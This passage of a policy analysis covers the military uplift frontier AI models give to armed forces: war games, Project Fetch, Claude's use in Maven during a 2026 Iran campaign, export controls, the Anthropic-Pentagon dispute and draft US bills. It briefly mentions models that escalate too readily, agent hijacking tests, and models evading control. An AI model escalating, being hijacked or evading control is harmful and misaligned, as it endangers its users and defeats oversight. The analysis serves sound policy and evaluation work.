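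These games measure how models behave when they are in charge. They did not compare human leaders playing with and without a model's advice, so they cannot show uplift. Their nuclear setting also puts them partly outside the conventional domain. They do provide some evidence about whether a model's advice would be good. A model that can reason several moves ahead about an opponent has a skill that military planners need, but a model that escalates too readily could leave its user worse off. A test of conventional planning would have to score both this reasoning skill and the tendency to escalate.

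Anthropic's Project Fetch, published in November 2025, is the closest thing here to an uplift trial, although it had no military purpose. The company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a commercial robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own software, and finally with the robot acting autonomously.

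The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball fully autonomously, but the team with Claude came much closer.

This design measures uplift, but the sample is small. Random assignment makes groups comparable only on average, and here there was just one team on each side. If Claude had made no difference, its team would still have had a 50% chance of being faster. The halved time is stronger evidence than a faster finish alone, but an especially good or badly organized team could produce a difference that large without any AI.

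Project Fetch suggests that a model can help non-specialists connect a laptop to unfamiliar hardware and read its sensors, which are also early steps in adapting a commercial drone for military use. It provides no evidence on jamming, coordinating many aircraft or carrying a weapon, which would be harder to learn and matter more to an adversary.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used AI on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. The best-known system was Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, ship and aircraft tracks, and classified intelligence. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude within Maven.

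*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary that draws on press reports, gives the result as roughly 1,000 targets generated and prioritized in the first 24 hours. It describes that tempo as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. According to Pentagon figures it cites, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

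These numbers document adoption, but they don't show how much Claude contributed, because nobody ran the same campaign without it. Maven has its own image-recognition models for finding targets and would have produced a list without a language model, though perhaps a shorter or slower one. The comparison with 2003 is even weaker evidence, because satellites, sensors and precision weapons improved over the 23 years between the two campaigns. A count of targets also doesn't measure whether they were the right ones. A system that doubled the number of targets but added many errors would score well on tempo and could still harm the army using it.

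Initial demonstrations of the Pentagon's priority AI projects could have provided better evidence. Kane and Chaudhry report that these were meant to show real capability in conditions close to operations, and that the Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for them. It missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by the time they wrote in August.

US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves American troops and cargo around the world, has given a more concrete account of saved time. In *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed Transcom's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson. When the war began, the command moved data scientists and engineers onto its operations center floor, where staff brought them problems as they came up. Samuelson gave the specialists 24 hours to deliver a first working version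 of each tool. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, all within Maven.

One tool searched incoming State Department cables for news that could affect transport, such as limits on bases or overflight. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize the previous day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. Samuelson said the summary used to take four or five people several hours.

That is a before-and-after comparison, so it is the closest thing to a measure of uplift in the record of the war. But it is one official's recollection, and the 15 seconds don't include the work of building the tool and feeding it data. Samuelson gave Vincent no error rate for the summaries. The number of apps is also weak evidence of their value, since some were dashboards and only some are still in use.

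Even if the saving was as large as Samuelson remembers, it would not transfer directly to an adversary. Transcom already had live data on its aircraft and cargo, a secure platform for that data, and engineers who could build a tool overnight. The American experience in the war is therefore a poor guide to how much the same model would help a militia or a weaker state.

Transcom could measure the tool's effect on accuracy as well as speed, using data it probably already has. It could give two groups of analysts the raw records from the same days of the war, let only one group use the tool, and check both groups' summaries against what actually moved. This would take a few days of staff time.

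## Whose military uplift should be restricted, and by what means?

Because states may lawfully keep conventional forces, a finding that an AI model gives strong conventional uplift is a reason both to restrict the model, given what an adversary could do with it, and to buy it for one's own armed forces.

The right response also depends on who the user is. Non-state armed groups have no lawful claim to military help, while allies usually have a good one. Most of the policy debate is about rival states, above all China, which have lawful armies that the United States does not want to strengthen.

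### The argument for denying access

The case for keeping models away from an adversary's conventional forces needs four premises:

1. Frontier models give those forces material uplift.
2. The adversary has no equally good substitute.
3. A restriction would actually deny it the uplift.
4. The benefit of denial exceeds the cost.

The first premise is plausible for staff work, but no published trial measures the uplift, and there is no agreement on how much would be "material". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) doubt even the general claim, arguing in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the reputation of military AI rests more on perception than on proven fitness for the job. The Iran war has since shown that a large military will rely on such systems, but not how much the systems contributed.

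An adversary would also inherit the models' weaknesses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Such a weapon may perform badly in East Asia, and the failure could be hard to notice before a battle.

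The second premise is the weakest, because the Chinese and US militaries could both start from the same free family of models, Meta's open-weight Llama. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of military AI systems includes ChatBIT, a command-and-control tool that China's People's Liberation Army had demonstrated but not, on the public record, deployed. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built it on an early version of Llama. The list also includes Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built for the US military from a later Llama model.

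ChatBIT is good evidence that China's military is interested in using AI models, but it is weak evidence of uplift because a demonstration doesn't show that any staff worked better. It is also out of date. Chinese companies now release open-weight models far stronger than the early Llama, so the army has little need for an American one. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put China's AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which agrees with CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

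A restriction can deny only the difference between the restricted model and the best substitute:

benefit of denial = (uplift from the restricted model − uplift from the best substitute) × share of use that the restriction blocks

Suppose a military staff needs 20 hours to plan an operation unaided, 5 hours with the best American model and 7 hours with a Chinese open-weight one. The American model's uplift is 15 hours and the Chinese model's is 13, so completely blocking access to the American model would add 2 hours per plan. If half of the staff's units still got the American model through intermediaries, the average delay would fall to 1 hour.

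Any one American model loses its edge in about eight months, but newer models replace it, so a restriction that worked could maintain an eight-month gap for years. How much this matters depends on the task. An eight-month-old model may be good enough for routine supply schedules, but the lag could be a serious handicap in drone warfare, where each side keeps adapting to the other's countermeasures.

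### What export controls can reach

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted open-weight models. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

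The exemption was sensible because a license requirement cannot recall weights that anyone can download, but it meant that the controls did not cover the models an adversary could most easily obtain. Controls on weights also do not stop a foreign user from sending questions to a model running in Virginia, since that user never receives the weights. Developers would have to stop such users by checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts.

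Weights can also leave the country through theft. IAPS recommended that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and data centers to help them detect threats to the weights. IAPS also proposed a small pilot to find out whether advanced security for running models is feasible and what it costs. Unlike most restrictions, preventing theft does not make a company lose lawful customers.

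The newest control, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such data centers had let Chinese developers use chips they couldn't import.

This rule is mainly relevant to the second premise, because it makes future substitutes harder to train. It does little about models that Chinese companies have already released, which an army can run on far fewer chips than it took to train them. It also affects Chinese developers of translation software and medical tools as much as those with military customers.

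One rule was based on the amount of training computation, and the other is based on the type of chip and the customer, so neither depends on a test of military uplift. A finding by the TRAINS Taskforce could still help officials decide whether the benefits of such controls outweigh their drawbacks.

### The costs of restriction

Restrictions can hurt research as well as sales. Simmons-Edler and colleagues pointed out that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so almost any advance can look militarily relevant. This gives governments an incentive to restrict publications and researchers' travel. They expected controls on hardware to spread to software and algorithms, and warned that officials who don't understand the military implications may overregulate to guard against the worst case.

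The rescission of the weights rule shows that such a spread is not inevitable. Their point about uncertainty is stronger, and it is a reason to test models better whether or not one favors restriction. An agency that knew only that a model was "powerful" might restrict everything, but it could write a narrow rule if it knew that the model helped with logistics and not with targeting.

Denying access to an American model is easiest to defend when the model is closed and far ahead on a specific military task, and its developer can identify its users. The case is weakest when a comparable open-weight model already exists, because even an armed group with no AI industry can download it, though the group may lack the servers to run it well.

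### Rapid adoption and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has responded to AI's military value mainly by acquiring more AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. A new Barrier Removal Board received authority to waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by statute. On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which also called for deploying new models within a month.

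A reasonable argument for this speed is that if rivals will have similar models in eight months, an army that spends a year approving each one gives up its whole lead. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they object that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. One of the June memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means that systems should be reliable, robust and controllable, but the memorandum didn't put an office in charge of this work or direct money to it.

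Kane and Chaudhry cite results from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that measures how often models invent answers. Frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of its short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range is a reason to test each model on the task at hand. They add that skipping such tests can slow adoption, because operators avoid systems they don't trust.

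Pentagon officials also want companies to prevent misuse by others. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said on 4 June that developers must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Michael was worried about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos. His remark is therefore evidence of concern about hacking, but it doesn't establish that he wants companies to withhold help with logistics or campaign planning.

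The department, however, wanted its own use of Claude to extend to any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

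Michael's demand and the department's position in the dispute are compatible if companies should guard against adversaries while elected governments decide how their own forces fight. The best argument for this division of responsibility is democratic accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled, and a company that knows its model is unreliable has a good reason not to sell it for uses where mistakes kill people. Manufacturers in other industries also refuse to sell their products for unsuitable uses.

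Anthropic's two limits did not restrict conventional uplift in general. Both allowed planning, intelligence and logistics work, and Claude helped to generate and prioritize targets in Iran. One company's refusal also denies the Pentagon little, because eight vendors are available. Denying China one American model may achieve little for the same reason.

### The critics of national security framing

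Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and some safety organizations use the prospect of an arms race with China to justify faster military adoption. They say that in doing so, these groups replace established safety engineering with weaker methods that keep the same names, such as "red-teaming" and "safety case."

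They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a technology is to cause harm from society's job of deciding, through its democratic institutions, how much harm to accept in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or about 100 deaths a year in a population of one million. Nobody has set a comparable public limit for a language model that helps choose targets.

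The critics also reject the idea that AI is safe enough once it makes no more mistakes than an average person. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways, so they can pose different dangers even at a similar error rate. For example, a tired analyst might misread one photograph, but a faulty model could repeat the same mistake at every headquarters that uses it.

Defenders of rapid adoption can answer that Starr's number applied to power stations, whose customers could wait for a safer design, whereas an army facing a better-equipped opponent may lose lives by waiting. But Khlaaf and Myers West argue that an insecure or unreliable system gives the opponent something to exploit, so rushing adoption may weaken the army it was meant to help. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking make that a realistic concern.

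The disagreement depends largely on how much advantage an army loses in each month of testing and how many serious faults that month would reveal. Neither can be determined from public evidence. The criticism concerns systems that a military deploys itself, so it gives no reason to avoid measuring an adversary's uplift. But it is a good reason not to use a finding of large uplift as an excuse to shorten safety tests at home.

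Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose restricting particular uses of models instead of access to them. A military system would receive extra oversight if it depends on machine learning that brings AI-specific risks and also helps make decisions about lethal force, even if only by advising a human. This would cover a language model that recommends targets but not one that schedules fuel deliveries.

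Such a rule could apply equally to every army, so nobody would have to decide whose uplift is legitimate. But governments would have to apply it to themselves, and compliance would be hard to verify because officers can move a general-purpose model from logistics to targeting without changing the software. It also wouldn't stop an aggressor from using AI to supply an invasion.

### Leaving the domain out

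Many organizations have avoided the problem by covering other dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, calls the military use of frontier AI an important part of safety governance but excludes it as outside its research focus. A researcher from Beijing and another from Cambridge led the project, with contributors from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Such a group would probably have struggled to agree on whose military should receive less help, though the report doesn't give that as the reason for the exclusion.

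Company policies follow a similar pattern. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions cyber offense, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment, but adds "other threats to national security", which could include conventional uplift.

Three American proposals from 2026 would give some of these categories legal force. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill leaked to Politico in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarized the leak. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is an unsigned policy paper.

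| Proposal | Dangers covered | Treatment of conventional military uses |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Help with CBRN or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and certain violent or property crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Conventional weapons not named; lawful federal activity excluded |
| Anthropic's draft, as told by TechSpot | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading control | Not among the grounds for blocking a model |
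| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Separate safety standards for America's own high-risk military AI |

Both bills address incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause about $1 billion in damage. A single bombardment can do either, so the scale of harm does not explain the omission.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers some conventional attacks that an AI model directs itself, but not the help a model gives people in carrying them out. A model that helped a hostile general plan a bombardment killing 500 people would not meet the definition, because the weapons are conventional and humans are in charge. A model that directed a terrorist drone attack with no meaningful human oversight might meet it, since the bill includes conduct that would be murder if a person did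 it. The same autonomous attack by a lawful army on enemy soldiers probably would not, because killing in lawful combat isn't murder.

The bill's test of acceptable risk is also uneven. It defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the largest developers would need licensed outside organizations to assess whether theirs are. Help to American forces could count as a benefit, but the same help to an enemy's artillery would not count as a catastrophic risk. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power and company size, but adding conventional weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk would probably take an act of Congress.

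Anthropic's draft would give military findings even less influence. An evaluator who discovered one of the listed dangers would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to stop the model's release. According to TechSpot, no other department could suspend the model. If that is right, the Pentagon could not block a release based on its own test of conventional uplift.

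The unsigned framework would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI models within six months. Nearly the same agencies belong to TRAINS, but the proposed scale omits conventional military capabilities, which the taskforce covers. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies and check their safeguards. For AI in high-risk American military missions, the paper proposes independent testing before deployment, as with a new weapon, and penalties for contractors that knowingly conceal serious risks. These rules would protect soldiers and civilians from faulty systems but would not limit an adversary's use of capable AI.

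There are reasonable arguments for leaving conventional uplift out of a licensing law. Legislators can ban help with nerve agents without harming much legitimate work, but a ban on help with military logistics would also block help to freight companies and relief agencies. A short list of restricted capabilities also lets a small testing center concentrate on dangers it knows how to measure.

But a law can require developers to report a danger without requiring them to withhold the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allows for systemic risks beyond its named categories. A bill could similarly require developers to tell the government confidentially if a model performed unexpectedly well at military planning. Officials could then compare the model with open-weight alternatives before deciding whether to restrict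 it, buy it, or both.
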